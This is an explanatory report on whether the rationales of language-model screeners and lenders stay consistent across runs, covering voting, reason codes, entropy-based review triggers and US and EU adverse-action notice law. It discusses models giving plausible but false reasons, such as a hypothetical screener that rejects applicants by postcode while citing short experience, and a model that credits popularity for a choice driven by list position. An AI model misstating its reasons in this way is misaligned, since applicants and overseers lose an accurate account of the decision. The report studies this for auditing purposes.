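A vote has a similar effect. Suppose the company runs the screener ten times per applicant and reports only the reasons that appear in more than half of the runs. In the ten rationales, missing SQL appeared seven times, short experience four times and the missing degree once, so the applicant hears only about SQL. If those rates hold and runs are independent, a new vote of ten would include SQL 85 percent of the time and experience 17 percent. With 50 runs per vote, the figures are over 99 percent and about 6 percent. The reported reasons become very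 steady, but they omit two gaps that could each lead to another rejection. If a verdict has many possible grounds and each appears in a third of the runs, the vote returns no reason.

Reason codes replace free text with a choice from a fixed list, such as "required skill missing" or "insufficient experience". In the résumé case, reasoning stability fell from 50 to 30 percent when a strict comparison wrongly counted "lacks SQL" and "no experience querying databases" as different reasons. Codes would restore the 50 percent, but the model would still choose different codes in different runs. Pawar and colleagues tested a similar method and found that their models' stated factors varied much less when they came from a fixed list, but the study did not separate the effect of a shared vocabulary from any real change in the models' choices.

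If each reason must quote the résumé, software can check that the quoted words exist. Shergadwala's results suggest that this rule could also make the reasons more consistent where only one passage fits, but the evidence is indirect because the study compared kinds of question, not prompts with and without such a rule. Tapwal and colleagues did require judges to cite passages before scoring, and misleading labels then influenced the judges much less. Their protocol also locked the judges' notes, so the citations may not have caused the improvement, and the study did not rerun judges to see whether they cited the same passages. Quotations work poorly for missing qualifications, because a résumé that doesn't mention SQL has no passage to quote. The model can quote the job requirement instead, but software then has to search the résumé for evidence that the model overlooked.

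### Uniform reasons that are false

All four options can make a false rationale look more reliable. The hypothetical screener that rejects applicants by postcode cites short experience in every run, so a vote would be unanimous for that reason. A list of job-related codes would not include "postcode", so the screener could not give its real reason. Quoting "eighteen months" from the résumé would be accurate but irrelevant to the decision.

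Karvonen and colleagues found that a model can make a steady choice but give a misleading reason for it. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. Voting over replies to the original list would have selected popularity as the reason, although position mattered far more.

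An employer can limit the damage by adding an "other" code with a free-text field and by keeping the individual rationales behind each vote. Neither step will reveal an influence the model never mentions, so the employer still has to change the input and rerun the model to find one.

### Keeping a set of explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, starts from the view that no single explanation should carry the whole weight. The July 2026 paper extends the Rashomon effect from models to explanations. Its system, RashomonLLM, explains patterns in tables of data, such as which customers leave a bank, and uses three roles played by a language model:

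1. An explanation agent reads records with known outcomes and writes rules that account for them. In each round, software hides a random fifth of the features from it, so that it can't always rely on the same ones.
2. A prediction agent uses the rules to predict outcomes.
3. A reflection agent reads the wrong predictions and revises the rules. The cycle repeats until the errors level off.

The system repeats this with different wordings of the first prompt, producing 50 explanations by default. Software splits the explanations into separate claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when the customer is new", and counts how many explanations contain each claim. The final summary includes the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

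Li argues that any explanation simpler than the pattern it describes must fail somewhere, and bounds how badly. Suppose an explanation has an average extra error of δ on some group of cases, and the share of new cases that come specifically from that group rises by λ. If ε₀ is how far its overall error differed from the true pattern's error before the shift, its extra error afterwards is at least

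λδ − ε₀

With δ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01, this is 0.04. In screening, the explanation "this model rejects people with short experience" might fit past applicants well but fail when more applicants come from a disfavored postcode.

On the bank data, RashomonLLM predicted 92.1 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 90.3 percent when the same model predicted without explanations. The number of explanations made little difference, with accuracy at 91.8 percent for 10 and 92.0 percent for 200. This comparison didn't test the model with only one explanation, so it doesn't show how much using several helps. Temperature also made little difference, with accuracy between 91.7 and 92.1 percent at every setting from 0 to 1. These tests measure predictive accuracy and don't show whether a second full run would return the same claims.

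Li acknowledges that the summary is itself a single explanation, but argues that independent explanations are unlikely to be wrong in the same places. That is reasonable if they are independent, but one language model wrote them all from the same data. If the model tends to overlook something, most of the 50 explanations may omit it, in which case the vote will omit it too.

Li also uses "faithful" differently, for explanations that match the real relationship between features and outcomes in the data. A model's rationale, by contrast, is faithful if it reports what drove the verdict. An employer could bring the two meanings closer by giving RashomonLLM a table of the screener's past decisions to explain. If the table included postcodes, RashomonLLM's rules might reveal the bias, but they would describe the screener's behavior across many applicants, not the cause of one rejection.

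For a single applicant, the employer could keep the full set of reasons instead of taking a majority vote. One line is enough to record that missing SQL appeared in seven of ten rationales, short experience in four and the missing degree in one, and it keeps the two reasons that a majority vote would have removed.

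## Disagreement among rationales as a warning sign

A company that keeps all the rationales from repeated runs can also measure how much they differ and use that to decide which cases a person should check. The hope is that a model will keep citing the same reasons when it has good grounds for a verdict and make up new ones when it is guessing.

### From ten rationales to a review decision

The procedure has six steps:

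1. Run the same prompt *n* times and save each verdict and rationale.
2. If the verdicts themselves disagree, send the case to a person.
3. Otherwise, extract the reason set from each rationale.
4. Group the rationales that cite the same reasons. Let p_c be the share of rationales in group c.
5. Compute the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.
6. Send the case to a person if H is above a threshold. If not, let the verdict stand.

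Entropy is 0 bits when every rationale cites the same reasons, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when no two match. In the ten-run résumé case, the four groups have shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.76 bits

The same formula applied to the verdicts gives 0, because all ten runs rejected the applicant. A company that monitored only verdicts would have no reason to look at this case. With a threshold of 1 bit, the procedure would send the case to a recruiter.

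The company can choose the threshold from past cases whose right verdict it knows, or from its budget for review. If recruiters can check one application in ten, it sets the threshold so that the 10% with the highest entropy go to them. Researchers usually judge a warning signal by its AUROC, here the probability that a wrong verdict gets a stronger warning than a right one. But as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains, the AUROC averages over every possible share of cases reviewed, whereas a company uses only one or a few.

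### Voting, semantic entropy and stable explanations

The oldest idea behind this procedure is *self-consistency*, which samples several step-by-step answers and returns the most frequent one, originally to improve accuracy. Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that developers have since used the share of samples that give the most frequent answer as a measure of confidence.

*Semantic entropy* extends this to free text, where two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two samples together if an entailment model gives a probability above 0.5 that each implies the other, then computes the entropy of the groups. Steps 4 and 5 above do the same with reasons instead of answers.

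In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) applied the idea to explanations. They gave older GPT models math and commonsense questions and first asked how confident the models were in their explanations. The ratings averaged 94.46 percent and nearly all were close to 100, so they couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. The researchers then measured how much each explanation changed across ten paraphrases of the question, or across five runs at a temperature of 1.

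One study concludes that explanations vary less when the answer is right, but its significance tests give this little support. Of 20 comparisons between right and wrong answers, only four were significant at the 0.05 level, all with the older InstructGPT model on math problems. The study also reports that less variable explanations are more faithful. This finding is based on averages for five datasets, one of which did not fit the pattern for step-by-step explanations.

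Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, looked at where explanations lead instead of how much they resemble each other. Their method samples several explanations, feeds each one back to the model with the question, and reads off the probability of each answer. It then averages these probabilities:

confidence(a) = Σₙ wₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σₙ wₙ

An explanation's weight is the probability the model gives that the explanation follows from the question. Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and lead to "reject" with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The confidence in "reject" is the weighted average of these probabilities, 1.495 / 2.0, or about 75 percent.

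They tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice questions with five samples per question. These are the average AUROCs, using the better of their two versions for each model:

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among answers | Stable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.610 | 0.789 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4 | 0.671 | 0.801 | 0.859 |

The gain over plain answer agreement is small for GPT-3.5. It is larger for GPT-4, but that test used only 100 questions per set. GPT-4 got 92 percent of the physics questions right, which left about eight errors to detect. With GPT-3.5, explanations written before the answer gave better warnings than explanations written after it on all five sets.

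### Tests against wrong answers

Agreement among answers usually predicts errors better than a model's stated confidence does. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for agreement and 0.636 for stated confidence on grade-school math. The advantage can shrink on harder questions. On 50 graduate-level science questions, Ding found that the differences between the two were within the margin of error.

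The evidence that rationales improve these warnings is more limited and more mixed. *ChainUQ* (2026), a trained detector that uses the consistency of a model's reasoning, improved average AUROC by 3.1 percent in relative terms. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) combined answer agreement over five samples with a signal about the structure of the reasoning. Adding this signal raised the AUROC for DeepSeek R1 from 0.889 to 0.931 on synthetic math problems. But it made the warnings worse for both DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

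Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran the closest test of the résumé situation in *Unanimously Wrong*. They sampled eight answers with rationales for each medical exam question and looked separately at the questions on which all eight answers agreed. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the answers were unanimous on 746 questions from the MedQA set and wrong on 100 of those (13.4 percent). Agreement among answers can't distinguish the wrong answers from the correct ones here, because it is the same for all 746 questions.

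They took the concluding claim from each rationale and used an entailment model to measure how far the claims supported one another. For claims i and j, let e_ij be the probability that i implies j. The score is the average of min(e_ij, e_ji) over all pairs, so two claims count as agreeing only if each implies the other. As an active check, the system also searched for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer and had the model answer again with those documents in view.

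| Warning signal, unanimous answers only | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 0.5 |
| Support among rationales | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.599 |
| Whether the answer survives contrary documents | 0.642 |
| Probability the model gave its own text | 0.680 |
| Rationales and contrary documents combined | 0.685 |
| Same, plus the probability of the text | 0.730 |

Disagreement among rationales carries some information that the votes lack, but slightly less than the model's stated confidence does. Its AUROC of 0.587 is not much use to a company with few reviewers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, reviewing the tenth of cases with the most scattered rationales would catch about 15 percent of the errors, compared with 10 percent for a random tenth. The error rate among the remaining cases would be 12.6 percent, only slightly below the 13.4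 percent for all cases.

The combined score did better. Wang and colleagues let 55 percent of the unanimous answers stand, and 9.0 percent of those were wrong. The 45 percent left for review therefore held more than 60 percent of the errors. Their rule also guarantees, with a set level of confidence, that the error rate stays under a chosen limit. But the limit here was 15 percent, which the unanimous answers already met without review. With a limit of 10 percent and more data for setting the threshold, only 22 percent of the unanimous answers could stand.

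All of these tests need questions with known answers. An employer has no such answers for its applicants, so it would need people to decide a sample of cases carefully before it could check whether disagreement among rationales predicts the model's mistakes on them.

### False alarms from several true reasons

High entropy can also mean that a rejection has several independent grounds and the model names a different one in each run. The rejection in the ten-run case is correct, but it would still go to a recruiter because its entropy is 1.76 bits.

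This can put the review queue in the wrong order. If a model names one of k true grounds at random in each run, the entropy approaches log₂ k. An applicant who fails four requirements would score close to 2 bits, while an applicant whom the model rejects in every run for the same mistaken reason would score 0. The recruiter would then spend time on the clearest rejections and never see the mistake. This problem is probably smaller for exam questions with a single right answer, so the figures from Wang and colleagues may be optimistic for screening.

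One remedy is to ask the model for every reason in each run, which made small models' rationales more complete in Arunkumar's study, though not necessarily more alike. Another is to count contradictions instead of differences. An applicant can lack both SQL skills and a degree, so two runs that each cite one of these don't contradict each other. But if one run credits the applicant with eighteen months of experience and another with three years, at least one has misread the résumé. Even a contradiction doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong, as with the varying word counts in Shergadwala's audit.

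Becker and Soatto's method largely avoids the problem. If missing SQL, short experience and a missing degree each lead the model to "reject", its confidence in rejection is high however often the reasons change. But the method needs access to the model's answer probabilities, which a company renting a model may not have.

### Silence when the model is steadily wrong

If a model makes the same mistake and gives the same reason in every run, its rationales have an entropy of 0. The postcode screener, which always cites short experience, would therefore never trigger a review.

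On hard questions, models commonly repeat the same wrong answer. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, Wang and colleagues found that 29 percent of questions got eight identical answers, and 79.0 percent of those answers were wrong. In Ding's audit, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases on graduate-level science, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The more recent Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88 percent of 48 questions, but answered only 58 percent of all 48 correctly.

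Reasoning before answering may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If ten wrong samples split 5, 3 and 2 over three answers, C is 28/90, or 0.31. If all ten give the same answer, C is 1 and a vote will confirm the mistake. On open-ended problems, reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers.

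Using different models helps somewhat. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added disagreement between models to disagreement within one, which improved the AUROC on a set of ambiguous questions for four of five small models, from 0.645 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. But different models also share mistakes. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimous and truly wrong on 4 of 198 problems. On one of these, all four gave a chemical energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Comparing their reasons would probably not have helped, since the models failed for the same reason.

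Contrary evidence can expose some of these cases. In the experiment with contradicting documents, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 percent of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of cases where it was correct. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without the documents changed none of the 746 answers, so the documents mattered more than the invitation to reconsider. Still, roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change. A comparable test for a résumé screener would be to change the applicant's details and run the model again.

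### The number of runs and their cost

Ten runs per applicant require ten screening calls and ten extraction calls, plus up to 45 comparisons if the software compares every pair of rationales. For 1,000 applicants, that is 20,000 calls before any comparisons. Wang and colleagues report a median of 114 seconds per question for the check with contrary documents, in addition to 72 seconds to produce the original answers.

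Fewer runs cost less but miss more disagreement. With the shares in the résumé case, there is a 34 percent chance that two runs cite the same set of reasons, which gives an entropy of 0. The chance that all runs agree falls to 14 percent with three runs and 3 percent with five. Five runs can also produce only seven different entropy values, so many applicants will tie at the threshold and the company cannot match its review budget exactly. The maximum entropy depends on the number of runs, so a threshold chosen for ten runs doesn't suit five.

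Five runs may be a reasonable minimum, though the evidence comes from exam questions. Becker and Soatto saw steady gains up to five explanations on medical and legal questions, but the gains leveled off sooner on commonsense questions. Stopping once the answers agree also saves money. In a simulation on Ding's data, it used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. But a company that stopped as soon as the verdicts agreed would miss variation in the reasons, so it would need to wait until the sets of reasons agreed.

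The runs also need a temperature above zero, because rounding differences alone say little about how many other reasons the model might have given.

### Showing several outputs to people

Once a case reaches a recruiter, the company has to decide how many of the rationales to show. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of showing people several outputs in a study with 252 participants. Participants read one, two or three AI-written answers to the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, with matching details. They then answered comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

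People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI but understood the material better. Both effects were strongest with two passages, and three passages tended to lower comprehension. This suggests showing a recruiter two contrasting rationales instead of ten. But the study only tested passages that disagreed about the answer, and after a unanimous rejection a recruiter would see different reasons for the same answer.

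Ten rationales for rejecting an applicant all argue for the same side. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible various answers were before and after reading a model's arguments. Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, especially when the answer was correct. When people read arguments on both sides, the effects roughly averaged out. A company could therefore ask the model for the best case for shortlisting the applicant and show it next to the reasons for rejection.

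A recruiter's own view of the applicant may matter more than disagreement among the rationales. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had people judge models' moral reasoning, some of it with planted errors, and found that their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they spotted the error. They noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. A recruiter who already thinks the applicant is weak may approve a rejection without noticing that a rationale leaves out a reason. Listing how many rationales cite each reason would make omissions easier to see.

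## Reasons for refusal under credit and consumer law

US federal law requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant its actual reasons. The lender therefore has less freedom than an employer, which can collect ten rationales for a rejection and choose which ones to show and to whom.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. Since 1976 it has also required them to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a creditor 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A creditor that refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit must either state its reasons in an *adverse action notice* or tell the applicant how to get them.

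The notice must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or its passing score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Naming the factor is enough, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But the lender must name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment.

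The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give. The CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't explain what to do about an applicant with six grounds for refusal, each enough by itself. Listing all six seems safer, because the ban on omissions is a requirement and the limit of four is advice.

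### Notices about credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a refusal draws on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on the applicant. The lender must identify the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and, in order of importance, up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Unlike ECOA's notice rule, these duties extend beyond creditors to employers, landlords and insurers, so they can cover a résumé screener that uses a consumer report.

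Disclosing the key factors behind a credit score doesn't satisfy ECOA. A score might be low because of large card balances, while the lender refused the loan because the applicant's income was too small for it. A language model with the credit report in its prompt could easily copy the score factors into the notice, which would then explain the score instead of the refusal.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

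The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty is the same whatever technology makes the decision, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations.

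Under Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024), a lender can't tick the closest item on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if that item isn't the actual reason. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) dated May 12, 2025. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. It gave general reasons for the withdrawal, which were that it wanted to keep only guidance that reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back its own enforcement, and considered guidance non-binding.

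The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) does not question the content of the two circulars. The National Consumer Law Center's summary says the same of every document in the notice, which is slightly too strong because a footnote in the notice criticizes a 2023 opinion on bank fees. The CFPB's online copy of the 2022 circular carried no withdrawal note in July 2026, so a compliance officer could easily mistake it for current guidance.

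The circulars never imposed legal requirements. The binding duties come from ECOA and Regulation B, and the withdrawal changed neither these nor the official interpretation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that an April 2026 rule amended Regulation B but kept its notice requirements. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page summarizes the rule as removing the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. A law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), gives the effective date as July 21, 2026 and describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against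 the rule is going ahead and that Illinois has enacted its own standard based on unequal results.

State attorneys general, bank regulators and private plaintiffs can also enforce ECOA. The 2022 circular relies on two decisions, from 1983 and 2004, in which courts explained that the notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, since a lender that must explain itself is less likely to discriminate, and partly to show applicants what to improve or correct. Neither case concerned reasons written by a language model, so how the rule applies to them has to be argued from its text and purposes.

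### Which reasons count as principal

More than one list of reasons can be lawful even for an ordinary scoring model. The CFPB's interpretation describes two methods of choosing them, and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. One method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. The other compares the applicant with the average of everyone who applied. In this invented scorecard, the methods disagree:

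| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 28 | 24 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 31 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects credit history (18 points short) and income (15 short), while the second selects time in the job (19 short) and income (18 short). Both lists comply, although the model and the refusal are the same. But a lender that uses either method will get the same list each time it processes this application. A language model that writes its own reasons follows no fixed method, so the regulation's allowance for different methods doesn't obviously cover it.

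Shanklin and colleagues examine how tests of faithfulness can disagree. *Sufficiency* keeps only the cited parts of the input and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. *Comprehensiveness* removes the cited parts and measures how much the model's score falls. If an applicant has two independent grounds for refusal and the explanation cites one, the explanation passes the sufficiency test because that ground is enough for a refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test because the other ground remains.

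They argue that neither test is the correct one in general. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation claims, which changed inputs bear on that claim and how to combine the results, and then justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. Their analysis covers numerical feature scores and lists of selected features, not free prose, but a prose rationale raises the same questions once someone has extracted the factors it cites.

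Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons given in adverse action notices. It compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. To find a factor's share, software switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score that the factor causes. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

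The choice of reference profile affects the result. The bank's researchers illustrated the method with a strong profile, at the 75th percentile on each factor. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile close to the cutoff better serves the rule's purposes, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

Factors that act together are harder to handle. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the default risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The software switches the factors one at a time and averages the results over different orders. Whichever of the first two it switches second gets the full 4, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names the missed payments and the inquiries, even though correcting either the history or the credit use alone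 would remove all 4 points. If the credit use figure in the file was wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Judging each factor by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't solve the problem. If the 4 points applied whenever *either* factor was bad, correcting one would change nothing, and the method would identify neither as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which treatment the law requires. Reasons must be accurate, but the rule doesn't define the principal reason when factors interact.

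### When the model decides and explains itself

The official interpretation doesn't fit a language model that reads a loan application and replies "refuse" with reasons. Its comments on scoring systems assume that the lender scored particular factors. For other decisions, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and here no person made the decision. The general requirement that the reasons describe the factors actually considered still applies.

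Suppose a model refuses a loan in all ten runs, and its rationales split as they did in the résumé case. Five cite too much debt, two cite debt and a short credit history, two cite only the short history, and one cites a missed payment. Any of the ten could have been used as the notice. The table shows how many would be exactly right, depending on the actual reasons for the refusal.

| Actual principal reasons | Notices that state exactly these reasons |
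|---|---|
| Debt | 5 of 10 |
| Short history | 2 of 10 |
| Missed payment | 1 of 10 |
| Debt and short history | 2 of 10 |
| All three | 0 of 10 |

If the refusal rested on the same grounds every time, at least half of the possible notices would misstate them, whatever the grounds were. A lenient reviewer might accept a notice that adds a lesser factor the model weighed. If debt was the only principal reason, that reviewer would accept seven notices and reject three. In general, the share of exactly correct notices can't exceed reasoning stability, which is the share of runs in the largest group of equivalent rationales.

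Inconsistent rationales across runs don't prove that the notice one applicant received was wrong. The legal question is whether that notice matches the decision. If the model explains before it decides, the grounds may also change between runs, and each rationale could be true of its own run. The lender would then have to send the rationale from the run that made the decision. If it reran the model and sent the rationale that read best, the notice might describe a different run.

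The same risk arises if the lender gives reasons only on request, as Regulation B allows. If the model writes them when the request arrives, they will come from a new run, perhaps on a newer version of the model.

Consistent reasons can still break the rule. A majority vote over these runs would name only debt, even if the short history was also a principal reason. A model like the postcode screener, which always gives the same false reason, would break the rule in every notice. Variation is therefore a reason to investigate a notice, but consistent reasons are not a defense.

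### When a scoring model decides and a language model writes the notice

Many lenders already have a scoring model and may add a language model only to write the letters. The rule is clearer in this case. If the score caused the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. A language model that is given the application but not the scoring model's workings has to guess which factors mattered. It might cite the applicant's frequent changes of address when the scoring model has no such input. That reason would breach the rule even if it was true and a loan officer would have found it relevant.

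Variation between drafts is strong evidence of a breach in this case, because the scoring model's factors and weights don't change between runs. If one draft lists income and another lists credit history as the reason for the same score, at least one of them probably omits a principal reason or adds a minor one.

Lenders often combine scoring with a review by a loan officer, and the interpretation ties the reasons to the stage that the applicant failed:

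- If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors.
- If the applicant passed the scoring and the officer then refused, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scoring model used the same factors.
- If the score was in a middle band and the officer then refused, the reasons must come from both stages.
- If one fact triggers automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that fact.

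A language model with the whole file in its prompt might draw reasons from any stage of the evaluation, and might choose different ones each time. It could also easily mention a missing payslip, but a lender that had enough information to decide, and did so, can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.

The lender can avoid most of this by using software to select the reasons, with a method like those in the interpretation, and giving the language model only those reasons.

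### When a language model rewrites reason codes

When software chooses the reasons first, as fixed codes, the language model only has to put them into readable prose. This is the safest of the three arrangements because most variation between runs should be harmless paraphrase.

Small changes in wording can matter legally. In an example from Regulation B, a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A model might use the two phrases interchangeably. It might also report an applicant's profession as an income problem, as in the 2023 circular's example, or merge two codes into one vague sentence. Any of these errors could appear in one run and not in the next.

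The regulation doesn't require an explanation of how a factor counted against the applicant, so a language model that adds one creates unnecessary legal risk. The explanation may still help the applicant, since "time in current job" doesn't tell someone how long would have been enough. But it must also be true of the scoring model, and the reason codes alone don't show whether it is.

When a loan marketplace sends one notice giving several lenders' reasons for refusal, it must make clear which reasons belong to which lender. A language model that summarizes three lenders' reason codes in one paragraph could easily mix them up. The lenders are not liable for such a mistake if they gave the marketplace accurate information on time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

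Even perfect rewriting can't correct a wrong reason code. If the list has no code for the real reason and the software picks the nearest one, every version of the letter will give the same inaccurate reason.

ECOA also prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Veldanda's experiment with changed names gave some reason to suspect that models explain the same decision in more detail to some groups than to others. If a lender's letters differed in this way, an applicant could argue that the letters were discriminatory, even if the codes were correct and the credit decisions were fair.

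### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado will let applicants check the reasons for a refusal against the data used to make it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules extend to those activities. The data in a language model's prompt stay the same even when its rationale changes, so this disclosure should be more stable than a generated reason, but it would not show applicants which data mattered.

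Several EU laws give people a right to an explanation, including Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

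That suggestion resembles a counterfactual test. If a model gives debt as the reason for a refusal in one run and a missed payment in the next, the lender would find it hard to defend either rationale as an account of the principles actually applied, unless it had changed the data and confirmed that the result changed as the rationale implied. This is an inference from the judgment, which did not concern a language model.

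The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies from November 20, 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also respond and request a human review. Countries implement the directive through their own laws, so the details may differ.

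Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and it is debatable whether people can rely on Article 86 before those duties begin.

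None of these EU provisions specifies how many reasons to give or how to choose them, and none requires two explanations of the same decision to match. As in the United States, inconsistent explanations would be a legal problem mainly because they would show that some are inaccurate or incomplete.

### Records that would let a reviewer test a notice

Regulation B has general rules on keeping records, but they predate generated reasons. A reviewer who has only the letter can check whether it is specific and whether its facts match the application, but not whether it describes the decision. These records would make a proper test possible:

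| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the system message, lending policy and any inserted date | Whether the model had the facts that the notice cites |
| Model version, any fingerprint from the provider, temperature and reasoning setting | Whether a rerun would use the same system |
| Every sampled verdict and rationale, with times | Whether the notice came from the run that decided, and which reasons the lender left out |
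| Rule for choosing or combining the runs | Whether a vote removed a principal reason |
| Factor scores, cutoff, reference profile and stage of refusal | Whether the reasons came from the right part of the process |
| Reason codes and the final letter | Whether the rewriting changed or dropped a reason |

For the second and third arrangements, the reviewer mostly compares documents. The reviewer recalculates the principal reasons from the factor scores, checks them against the codes and then checks the letter against the codes.

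If a language model made the decision, the reviewer has to rerun the model on altered versions of the application. For a notice that cites three factors, the reviewer improves each factor alone, each pair and all three together, which makes seven combinations. Running each combination and the original application ten times takes 80 calls. If improving all three factors never changes the refusal, the notice omits something that was enough to cause it. If improving one factor alone usually leads to approval, that factor mattered.

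The reviewer also has to test factors that the notice doesn't mention. Rental and employment records are good candidates because PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that they can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. As in the postcode test, the reviewer should compare refusal rates.

Rerunning works only while the provider still offers the same version of the model. A lender could therefore run the tests on a sample of refusals when it makes them and keep the results.

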